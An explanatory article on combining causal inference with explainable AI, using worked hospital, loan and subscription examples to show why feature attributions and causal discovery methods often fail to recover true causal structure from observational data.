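# Can causal models and explainable AI be combined to recover true causal structure?

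## What do a causal model and an explanation of an AI system each describe?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Such a model is usually a function that a computer has fitted to past data. For example, a bank enters an applicant's details and gets back an estimated risk of default. The function can contain millions of numbers, and a list of them would not tell an applicant why the bank turned her down. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) traces the field's name to 2004 and its popularity to a later programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

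Causal inference is the study of how changing one thing would affect others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces its mathematical models back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The version most familiar in AI research comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The causes of a loan default, which lie in the borrower's life, need not resemble the causes of a prediction of default, which lie in the bank's software. Causal modeling and explainable AI still seem like natural partners, because a person who asks why a model gave some output generally wants to know the cause.

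### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and an outside noise term. The noise stands for everything that the model leaves out. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as

v ← f(pa, u)

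where v is the variable, pa its direct causes (its "parents") and u the noise. The arrow replaces the equals sign because the equation runs one way: the right-hand side produces the left. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the SCM.

The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables enter which equation but not the formulas, so an arrow means only that the effect depends on the cause in some way, without giving the size or sign of the dependence. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct effect.

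Take an invented hospital where half the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient's risk of death is 50% without treatment and 40% with it; a mild patient's is 10% and 5%. As an SCM, with U₁, U₂ and U₃ as independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

- severe ← yes if U₁ is below 0.5
- treated ← yes if U₂ is below 0.8 (severe patients) or 0.2 (mild patients)
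- died ← yes if U₃ is below the patient's risk of death, given severity and treatment

The graph has three arrows: from severity to treatment, from severity to death and from treatment to death. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For every 1,000 patients the equations give, on average, these records:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
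|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The first, association, is about how observing one thing changes what we should expect of another. Of the 500 treated patients, 165 (33%) died, compared with 90 (18%) of the 500 untreated patients. If we learn that a patient was treated, we should therefore expect a worse outcome.

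An intervention, written do(X = x), is an action that sets a variable to a value from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the equations, a constant replaces the variable's own formula. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the matching change in the graph as the removal of every arrow into X. The rest of the SCM stays the same. If the hospital treats everyone, half the patients are still severe, so the death rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If it treats nobody, the rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The treatment therefore saves lives, even though treated patients die more often when doctors choose whom to treat, because doctors give it mainly to the patients likeliest to die. A randomised trial carries out the same operation physically by letting a coin toss, rather than a doctor, decide who is treated.

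A harmful treatment can also look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. The drug helps only people with a natural resistance to the disease, and the physicians were in effect selecting those people by a symptom that only resistant people develop.

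A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Suppose a severely ill patient went untreated and died. Would she have lived if the doctors had treated her? Answering this takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise. An untreated severe patient dies when U₃ is below 0.5, so hers was somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
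2. Change the variable. Set her treatment to "yes".
3. Recompute. With treatment she dies only if U₃ is below 0.4. Four fifths of the possible values lie there, so the probability that she would have lived is 20%.

The procedure can also answer questions at the lower levels. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that it answers associational questions if the action step is omitted, and interventional questions if the abduction step is omitted.

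The hospital's records and randomised trials are not enough to establish that 20%. Suppose that each patient instead has two independent noise terms, one that decides whether she dies if treated and one that decides whether she dies if untreated. The table and the results of every randomised trial of the treatment stay the same. But the patient's death now carries no information about whether she would have lived if treated, and the probability that she would have is 60%. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme example with two SCMs. In both, a treatment makes no difference to the recovery rate, in observation or in a trial. Yet for a patient who took it and died, one SCM implies that she would certainly have died without it, and the other that she would certainly have lived.

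They also prove that such cases are the rule. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the SCMs in which a lower level determines the answer to every question at a higher one form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution would almost surely not be one of them. The theorem applies to data alone; with assumptions about the graph, people can compute the effects of interventions from observations, as in the hospital above. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". They add that the border between experiment and counterfactual is less sharp than researchers once believed, because a special kind of randomisation can measure some counterfactual quantities, such as how a diet would have affected people who would naturally have followed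 a different one.

### What explanations of AI systems contain

Explanations of trained models come in many forms, and three of them recur in the literature on causality.

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a model's output. Many attributions rest on the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and was meant for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model with M features, the formula is

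φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all M! orders in which the features can be added. S is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. So a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

Two features can be added in two orders. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, against an average of 10%. Knowing only her income raises the expected prediction to 18%, and knowing only her debts raises it to 14%. Income adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after debts, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 12. Debts add 4 points if they come first and 12 if they come after income, so their Shapley value is 8. The two values sum to 20 points, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average.

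The formula does not specify v, and the choice matters because a model cannot run without all its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the missing inputs. The observational version averages the model's output over people who share the known values. The interventional version sets the known inputs and fills in the others independently, which breaks the correlation between known and missing inputs.

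Interventional and observational Shapley values can differ when a model ignores an input that correlates with one it uses. Suppose a score equals the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the wealth of her neighbourhood correlates with income at 0.8 but does not affect the score. For an applicant one standard deviation above the mean on both, the interventional values are 1 for income and 0 for neighbourhood. If the two features are jointly normal, the observational values are 0.6 and 0.4. Neighbourhood gets 0.4 because learning its wealth raises the expected score by 0.8 if her income is unknown and by 0 if it is known, and the Shapley value averages the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a disagreement over which version to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum hold that the observational version mistakes association for causation,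 while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional one runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Other variants build a known causal graph of the world into the value function v.

A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to an input would have changed the model's output. For example, a loan applicant might be told that the model would have approved her loan if her income had been 4,000 higher. Methods usually look for the smallest such change. Carloni and colleagues warn that the name is misleading because these explanations are quite different from counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The search changes input values and reruns the model, without considering how the applicant would get the extra 4,000 or what else in her file would change along with it.

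The remaining kind of explanation looks at a model's internal parts, usually the activity of units in a neural network. Pearl's levels apply directly here, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A pattern of activity that predicts refusal is evidence of an association, but an earlier part of the network might produce both the pattern and the refusal, just as severity produced both treatment and death. Researchers who overwrite the pattern and see refusals change have evidence of an effect under the conditions they tested. The claim that a different pattern would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues find that papers in the field often describe evidence from one level in terms that belong to a higher one.

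### The world, the model, and whether they match

It helps to distinguish three questions: what causes what in the world, what causes the AI model's output, and whether the AI model's causal structure matches the world's.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model that used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Raising a participant's income in the model lowers the predicted risk, so income matters to the prediction. This doesn't establish whether more money would have kept any of the participants alive.

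A correct explanation of a model can be false as a claim about the world. In a hypothetical population, 20% of people have a chronic illness that makes it hard to work, so 80% of the ill have low incomes, compared with 20% of the healthy. Each year, 10% of the ill and 1% of the healthy die, whatever their income. A model trained only on income will correctly predict a risk of death of 5.5% for people with low incomes and about 1.5% for everyone else. An attribution method will correctly attribute the difference in its predictions entirely to income. But if a government raised every low income, 2.8% of the population would still die each year.

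A statement can also be false of the model but true of the world. The mortality model did not use body mass index, so its interventional Shapley value was zero, but that doesn't show whether body weight shortens lives. The observational Shapley value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with inputs the model did use, which isn't evidence of an effect either.

In medicine, mistaking an explanation of a model for an explanation of the patient can do harm. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes a model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor in the explanation. A clinician will readily conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop. That may be right, but the explanation shows only that the model used blood pressure. In CHAI's other example, a classifier correctly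 labelled a brain scan as cancerous. ReX, a tool that finds parts of an image sufficient for the classifier's label, highlighted the eyeball, which caused the classification but not the tumour.

CHAI classifies ReX as a causal method and says that people should not interpret attributions such as Shapley values causally. That seems right for observational Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values are a harder case because every term in their sum comes from setting inputs and measuring the output. They give causal information about the model, but an average over many settings does not give the effect of any single change.

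Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and observational versions should depend on the question. For a question about the model, they used a loan example and set each applicant's features to average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The model's predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. For a question about the world, they took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The fitted model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and the observational version spread the credit over the group. The result is encouraging for drawing up a list of genes to test, but the simulation made the task easier because the 40 genes produced the response by construction, so no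 hidden common cause could make a gene with no effect look important.

Whether a model matches the world can depend on which inputs it has. If a model is trained on the hospital's records to predict death from treatment alone, switching its treatment input from "no" to "yes" raises the predicted risk by 15 points, although treating everyone would actually lower deaths by 7.5 points. If severity is added as an input, the same switch lowers the predicted risk by 10 points for severe patients and 5 for mild ones, which are the true effects. But this model still overstates the full effect of severity, because it lacks the causal arrow from severity to treatment. Changing its severity input leaves its treatment input unchanged, whereas in the hospital sicker patients are more likely to be treated. Making a mild patient severe would raise her real risk by 33 points, from 9% to 42%, but the model's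 prediction rises by 35 points with treatment held at "yes" and 40 with it held at "no".

### Using a causal model and recovering one

The hospital calculation used a causal graph but did not discover it. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) makes the same distinction between questions about interventions and counterfactuals, which presuppose a causal model, and causal discovery, which tries to infer the graph from data, with or without experiments. Work that combines causality with explainable AI includes both kinds. In the 51 publications that Carloni and colleagues reviewed, some authors use causal concepts to build or repair explanations, others use explanations to suggest causal hypotheses that scientists could then test, and a third group mainly criticises current explanations for lacking a causal basis. Carloni and colleagues favour the approach that starts from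 causality. An explanation that takes a graph as given can be excellent, but its success is not evidence that the graph is right.

A network's causal structure is in one sense easy to recover, because its developers have its code and weights and can set any unit to any value. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on single neurons just reproduce the network's architecture, since each neuron affects those downstream of it. Karimi calls this exact causal discovery, and adds that a graph with billions of nodes is useless to a human reader. It is harder to find a much smaller causal model that is still faithful to the network, which researchers attempt by experimenting on the network's internal parts.

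Nobody can read the causal structure of the world the way they can read a program's code. In the hospital example, reversing the arrow between severity and treatment changes the conclusion. Suppose that staff recorded severity after treatment, and that treatment causes severe illness, so that 80% of treated patients become severely ill, against 20% of untreated patients. The four rows of the table stay the same, but severity is now a consequence of treatment rather than a confounder. The difference between the overall death rates is therefore the causal effect, and treating everyone instead of no one would raise deaths from 18% to 33%. To choose between the two graphs, an analyst needs information that is not in the table, such as the dates on which staff assessed each patient and began the treatment.

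## How much of a causal graph can data reveal?

The hospital's table doesn't show whether severity affects treatment or treatment affects severity. In other tables, the pattern of dependence among three variables sometimes leaves only one possible graph, and many causal discovery methods look for such patterns. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and named after their first initials.

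### The PC algorithm on three variables

Two variables are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same is true among cases that share the third variable's value. With three variables, PC works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first on its own and then given the third variable. If a test finds independence, delete the edge and record whether the test held the third variable fixed.
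3. If two variables have no edge between them but both have an edge to C, check the record. If they were independent without C held fixed, point both edges at C. C is then a collider, a common effect of the other two.
4. Direct any remaining edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

Suppose that infections and injuries occur independently in a town, each affecting 10% of people in a given month, and that the hospital admits everyone who has either. Infection and injury are independent in the town as a whole, so PC deletes the edge between them. Both stay dependent on admission in every test, so PC correctly points both remaining edges at admission. The reasoning behind step 3 is that holding a common effect fixed creates a dependence between its causes, whereas holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed removes one. Among the admitted patients, for example,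 10% of the injured have an infection, compared with 100% of the uninjured, who would otherwise not be in hospital.

Now suppose that infection causes fever and that doctors admit patients based only on fever. Infection and admission are dependent, but they are independent among people with the same temperature. PC therefore deletes the edge between them, and it does not make fever a collider because holding fever fixed made them independent. Three graphs remain: infection causes fever, which causes admission; admission causes fever, which causes infection; or fever causes both infection and admission. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. We can rule out the last two if we know how hospitals work, but not from the data alone.

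In the table of severity, treatment and death, every pair of variables is dependent, whether or not the third is held fixed. PC therefore removes no edges and cannot determine the direction of any. All six loop-free graphs with an edge between every pair remain possible, including the two that could not be distinguished using the table.

Three variables allow 25 loop-free graphs in total, which fall into 11 classes:

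| Edges left after the tests | Number of classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, meeting at a collider | 3 | 1 |
| Two, with no collider | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

So even with unlimited data and perfect tests, PC finds a unique graph in only four of the 11 cases.

### How the assumptions fail

PC assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a set of equations with such a cancellation. Applied to a drug whose dose depends on how ill the patient is, they read:

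- severity ← N₁
- dose ← severity + N₂
- symptoms ← 2 × severity − dose + N₃

Suppose the noise terms are independent and normal, each with variance 1. Each extra unit of the drug lowers the symptom score by one point, but sicker patients get more of the drug, and the two influences cancel exactly. Dose and symptoms are then uncorrelated and, because the variables are jointly normal, independent. PC therefore deletes the edge between dose and symptoms and points the other two edges at severity, as if dose and symptoms caused it. Both of those arrows are backwards, and the drug's effect on symptoms is missing.

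Exact cancellation is unlikely. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a proof that for any given graph the unfaithful cases have measure zero. Near-cancellation is a bigger problem in practice, because no test on a finite sample can reliably distinguish a very weak dependence from none. Kugler and colleagues cite work by Uhler and others showing that, in linear models with normal noise, cases with some dependence below a fixed threshold can make up a large share of the possible models, and that this share grows quickly with the number of variables and the density of the graph. They also cite a proof by Robins and others that, under faithfulness alone, no method can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size for every possible SCM. With enough data PC will find the right class for any particular faithful SCM, but an analyst can't know in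 advance how much data that requires.

PC also assumes that no two variables in the data share a hidden common cause. Suppose a clinic sends reminders about a screening test to a random half of its patients, which increases attendance. Health-conscious patients are more likely to attend, and they eat better, but the clinic doesn't record who is health-conscious. In the data, reminders and diet are independent, and both are related to attendance. PC therefore draws arrows from both reminders and diet to attendance. Only the arrow from reminders is correct, because changing a patient's diet would not affect whether she attends. Some other algorithms allow for hidden common causes, but they leave more of the graph undecided.

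### Two variables with identical data

With only two variables, there is no third one to hold fixed, and PC can establish only whether they are dependent. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. Two SCMs fit equally well:

| | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X₁ | X₁ ← N₁ | X₁ ← 0.5 × X₂ + N₁ |
| Equation for X₂ | X₂ ← 0.5 × X₁ + N₂ | X₂ ← N₂ |
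| Variance of N₁ and N₂ | 1 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 1 |
| Mean of X₂ among cases where X₁ happens to be 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of X₂ after do(X₁ = 2) | 1 | 0 |

The two SCMs give the same means, variances and correlation, which determine a joint normal distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only for interventions. If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₁ to 2 overrides the equation for X₁ and leaves X₂ unchanged.

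The example is one case of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Under this theorem, data from one level of Pearl's ladder almost always leave some higher-level questions unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this is always true of the step from observation to intervention. For every SCM, there is another that produces the same observations but different results under some intervention.

If the observed variables depend on one another, the rival can be a single hidden variable that sets all of them. Suppose each of the hospital's patients arrives with a hidden type that fixes her severity, her treatment and whether she dies, and that the types occur with the frequencies in the table. The records would look the same, but treatment would have no effect. The death rate would be 25.5% whether the hospital treated everyone or no one, instead of 22.5% and 30%.

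Even when two variables are independent in the data, an SCM in which one affects the other can fit as well as an SCM with no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment and a recovery that look like two unrelated coin tosses. In one SCM, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it would cure a quarter of the population, but none of those people choose to take it. Giving it to everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

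The theorem does not contradict PC, because PC's assumptions exclude rivals like these. But those assumptions need support from outside the data. Similarly, Ibeling and Icard prove that statistical methods can never verify an assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions from experimental results in general, even if the order of the variables in time is known.

### What an explanation inherits from the data

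An explanation of a model trained on observational data has the same limit. Suppose two SCMs imply the same distribution of observations but different results for an intervention. Any training set is then equally likely under both. Training a model on the data and explaining that model add no information about which SCM is true, so every possible explanation is also equally likely under both. An explanation therefore cannot show which SCM is right unless someone adds an assumption that rules one out or an experiment for which they imply different results.

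In the normal example, the best prediction of X₂ from X₁ is 0.5 × X₁ whichever variable is the cause, so a larger network or a better training method would not change it. For a model trained to make this prediction, the interventional Shapley value of X₁ is 1 when X₁ = 2. This value correctly describes the model under both SCMs, but it equals the amount that do(X₁ = 2) would raise the mean of X₂ only if X₁ is the cause.

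The argument limits only what an explanation can establish about the world. *Causality from Bottom to Top* (Weinberg, Premebida and Faria, 2024) points out that an explanation of a model extends to the phenomenon only if the model allows the causal question to be identified. Explanations may still help causal discovery by separating SCMs that imply different data, so there is some room for tools such as REX, which uses explanations to search for causal graphs. Karimi proves that access to the true SCM would be enough to answer the main questions people ask of explainable AI. That seems right, but observational data and a model fitted to them cannot supply the true SCM on their own.

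Even unlimited observational data can leave interventional questions unanswered. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of structural causal models in which the additional information needed to answer them grows with the square of the number of variables.

### What breaks the tie

One way to choose between two SCMs in the same class is to assume more about the equations. LiNGAM, which Shimizu and others introduced in 2006, assumes that all effects are linear, the noise is not normal, and there are no hidden common causes. To see why the distribution of the noise matters, let X₁ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let X₂ ← X₁ + N, where N is also −1 or +1.

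- Predicting X₂ from X₁ leaves an error of N, which is −1 or +1 regardless of X₁.
- The best linear prediction of X₁ from X₂ is X₂/2. When X₂ is −2 or +2, its error is always 0. When X₂ is 0, the error is −1 or +1.

When the noise is not normal, the error is independent of the predictor only in the causal direction. With normal noise it is independent in both directions, which is why the direction can't be determined in the normal example. For larger graphs, a version called DirectLiNGAM builds the causal order one variable at a time. At each step, it uses each remaining variable to predict the others and picks the one most nearly independent of the resulting errors. Once the order is complete, a regression selects each variable's direct causes from the variables before it.

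Additive noise models extend the idea to curved relationships. They assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) cites a result by Hoyer and others that if the function is strictly non-linear, the direction is identifiable for any noise distribution, including a normal one. Peters and Bühlmann showed that even a linear model with normal noise is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. Their condition does not determine the direction in the example of X₁ and X₂, because the noise variances are 1 and 0.75 whichever way the arrow points. Whether the condition holds also depends on the units of measurement.

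Methods can also lose accuracy when these assumptions are true but close to false. Kugler and colleagues ran DirectLiNGAM on simulated data with 50 variables and 1,000 samples, and its accuracy fell as they gradually made the noise closer to normal. They know of no theory that gives the sample size needed for a given departure from normality.

Changing environments offer another source of evidence, because a causal mechanism often stays the same when circumstances change, while a correlation may not. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ as in the normal example, and that in another region X₁ has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The slope for predicting X₂ from X₁ is 0.5 in both regions, but the slope for predicting X₁ from X₂ rises from 0.5 to about 1.14. This difference gives an analyst a reason to think that X₁ is the cause, assuming that the regions differ only in what determines X₁. Without that assumption,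 X₂ could be the cause, because a particular combination of changes in its variance, its effect on X₁ and the noise in X₁ would produce the same data.

An intervention needs weaker assumptions. In the normal example, setting X₁ to 2 in ten randomly chosen cases and averaging X₂ would usually be enough to tell a mean of 1 from a mean of 0. If the mean were near 0, an analyst would still have to intervene on X₂ to find out whether X₂ causes X₁ or a hidden variable causes both. According to Ibeling and Icard, experiments can always identify the graph if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes.

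### Simulated benchmarks

Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data because they can compare the result with the graph that generated the data. Reisach and colleagues found that the variances in common simulations can reveal the causal order. When each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, variance tends to increase along the arrows. They measured this with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance. The average in their simulations, which used typical settings, was above 0.94.

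They then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that fit the whole graph at once by continuous optimisation. Once every variable was rescaled to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the versions of GOLEM they tested could no longer recover the true graph or even its equivalence class.

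NOTEARS minimises squared prediction error, and with two variables the total error is smaller if the arrow runs from the lower variance to the higher. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, which can reverse the arrow. Varsortability is the share of causal paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. It is only 0.57 in the Sachs data, a real dataset of protein measurements from human cells.

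Kugler and colleagues question whether researchers should treat this pattern purely as a flaw. They cite evidence that it occurs in some real data, and argue that it could serve as an explicit assumption alongside faithfulness or non-normal noise. They also show that rescaling can introduce a different bias by pushing the simulated SCMs closer to unfaithfulness. Assuming the pattern is reasonable when there is an independent reason to expect variance to grow from cause to effect. Shared units alone do not justify that expectation. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far she misses, and the miss can vary less than the distance even if both are measured in centimetres.

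The choice of graphs also affects which method does better. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, which finds an equivalence class, and completed FLOP's answer by picking a graph from the class at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better, even though the noise met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Random graphs tend to have many colliders, so their classes are small and there was little left to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, where each class contains 50 graphs.

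### Results on real data

Results on real data are considerably weaker. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 SCMs and 13 real datasets. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds; a perfect score is 1. As a control, they put the variables in random order and regressed each on its predecessors. With observational data alone, the control's F1 averaged 0.24 across the three families of SCMs, compared with 0.29 for PC and 0.22 for LiNGAM. PC and LiNGAM made less than half as many errors as the control when errors were counted as the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph, though much of that advantage may come from drawing fewer arrows.

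*FoundCause* (2026), a neural network trained only on simulated SCMs, performed best on the SCMs, with F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.63, but its score fell to 0.21 on the real datasets. The highest score on the real datasets without interventions was 0.39, from another pretrained network, CDFM. In a separate test on simulated data, most of the improvement from adding samples came by 1,000, and performance leveled off after 2,000.

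Seven of the real datasets included experimental data, and the best score on these using that data was 0.46. This isn't directly comparable with 0.39, which is an average over all 13 datasets. When methods received the experimental data for these seven datasets, four improved, two barely changed and one got worse. So experiments can supply information that observations lack, but existing methods don't always use it well.

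The scores on real data are also less certain than those on simulated data, because Li and colleagues had to grade the methods against published graphs that nobody has independently verified. Some of the methods' apparent errors may be errors in those graphs. Causal Chambers is one attempt to solve this problem. It is a set of laboratory devices that *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes as having a known causal structure. A computer controls the devices' variables, so researchers can intervene directly and check a causal arrow by experiment.

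## Do the features a model relies on cause the outcome it predicts?

Because observational data reveal so little of a causal graph, researchers may take a shortcut. They train a model to predict an outcome, use an explanation method to find the features it relies on, and treat those features as the ones that matter in the world. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) gives examples from psychology, genetics, epidemiology and drug discovery, and says he has used explanation methods this way himself.

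When a model relies on a feature to predict an outcome, it is sometimes valid to infer that the feature causes the outcome. But this inference requires the causal graph to meet certain conditions, and a model can predict very well even when the graph doesn't meet them.

### A simulated subscription business

A simulation gives a clean test because the researchers know every true effect. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The article is part of the documentation of SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, and SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, co-wrote it.

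They trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict which customers would renew. The simulation gives each customer a score, and a higher score means a higher probability of renewal. Leaving out a constant, the score is

0.18 × product need + 0.10 × economy + 0.08 × monthly usage + 0.05 × discount + 0.015 × interactions + 0.005 × sales calls − 0.0025 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spend + a bonus for a recent upgrade + noise

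Product need is how much a customer feels she needs the product. XGBoost did not receive this variable or the number of bugs a customer had faced. Its eight inputs were the number of bugs she had reported, the state of the economy, monthly usage, discount, interactions with the customer, sales calls, ad spend and the time since the last upgrade.

SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the other appeared with the wrong sign.

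| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect according to SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative |
| Ad spend | None | Positive |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small |
| Economy | Positive | Positive, close to the truth |

Product need, a hidden confounder, causes the error about discounts. Salespeople in the simulation offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. A customer with a product need of +1 gets a discount of about 19% on average, while one with a need of −1 gets about 31%. The larger discount raises the second customer's score by 0.006, but her lower need reduces it by 0.36. XGBoost had no data on need, so it predicted that customers with large discounts were more likely to leave.

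Product need also explains the result for bugs. Customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs and report a larger share of them. Encountering a bug makes a customer slightly less likely to renew, and reporting one has no effect.

Product need had the strongest influence on renewal, but SHAP gave it no score because it was not an input to the model. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in the 2019 Apple Card case. Women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, but gender was not an explicit input, so the gap is hard to explain with attribution methods.

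Ad spend has a different problem, since no confounder is missing. The company advertised mainly to heavy users and recent upgraders, and XGBoost had data on both usage and time since the last upgrade. Once these are known, ad spend adds no information about renewal, so a perfect predictor would not use it. XGBoost used it because it favours simple models, and ad spend summarised both causes in a single number.

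The SHAP values for sales calls were too low because the XGBoost model also used the number of interactions as an input. Each call adds 0.005 to the score directly, 0.015 through the extra interaction and about 0.018 by raising product need. The numbers of calls and interactions are nearly equal in the data, and XGBoost assigned most of their shared effect to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

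SHAP correctly captured the economy's effect on renewal in the simulation, where the economy is independent of every other influence on renewal. Such independent drivers are uncommon in real data outside experiments.

### What double machine learning can repair

Double machine learning is a method for estimating the effect of one variable when the data include its confounders. It uses predictive models to subtract whatever the confounders can explain. In the hospital example, where sicker patients are more likely to be treated, it works as follows:

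1. Predict treatment from severity. The prediction is 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones.
2. Predict death from severity. The prediction is 42% for severe patients and 9% for mild ones.
3. Subtract both predictions from what actually happened, and fit a line that predicts the leftover part of death from the leftover part of treatment.

Among severe patients, the treated die 2 points less often than predicted and the untreated 8 points more often. Among mild patients, the treated die 4 points less often and the untreated 1 point more often. The fitted line has a slope of −0.075, so treatment lowers the risk of death by 7.5 points. This is the true average effect, although treated patients die 15 points more often in the raw records. (The match is exact because treatment varies equally in the two groups. In general, the slope gives more weight to groups in which treatment varies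 more.)

Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to ad spend, using the other seven features as possible confounders. The P-value was 0.85, so the data contained no evidence that advertising affects renewal. XGBoost was trained on the same data, but only to predict renewal, whereas double machine learning estimated the effect of ad spend from the small part of it that the other features could not predict.

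For discounts, double machine learning failed in the same way as SHAP. It estimated a large negative effect because it cannot adjust for a variable that is not in the data. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the reliable remedy is randomisation. A company could assign discounts at random. Where it can't assign a treatment directly, it could email a random group of customers to encourage them to take it up.

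An analyst also has to know which features to subtract. Sales calls cause interactions, so subtracting the influence of interactions would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Dillon and colleagues suggest including a feature when in doubt, since leaving out a confounder tends to create false effects, while including too much tends to hide real ones. That seems a sensible default, although including a collider, such as admission in the example of infection and injury, can also create a false effect.

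### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to the same value in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for this plot is identical to one that Pearl had derived for causal effects:

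E[Y | do(X = x)] = the average of g(x, c) over all records

Here g is the model's prediction, c stands for a record's other inputs, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the mean of Y after an intervention sets X to x.

Take a model that correctly predicts death from treatment and severity. Averaged over severity, its prediction is 22.5% with treatment set to "yes" in every record and 30% with treatment set to "no". These match the true death rates for treating everyone and treating no one. The agreement depends on three facts:

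- The model is accurate. Its prediction for a treated, severely ill patient equals the actual death rate among such patients.
- Severity is the only confounder. Among equally ill patients, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treated show what would happen to the others.
- Treatment does not change severity, so it is correct to average over the existing mix of patients.

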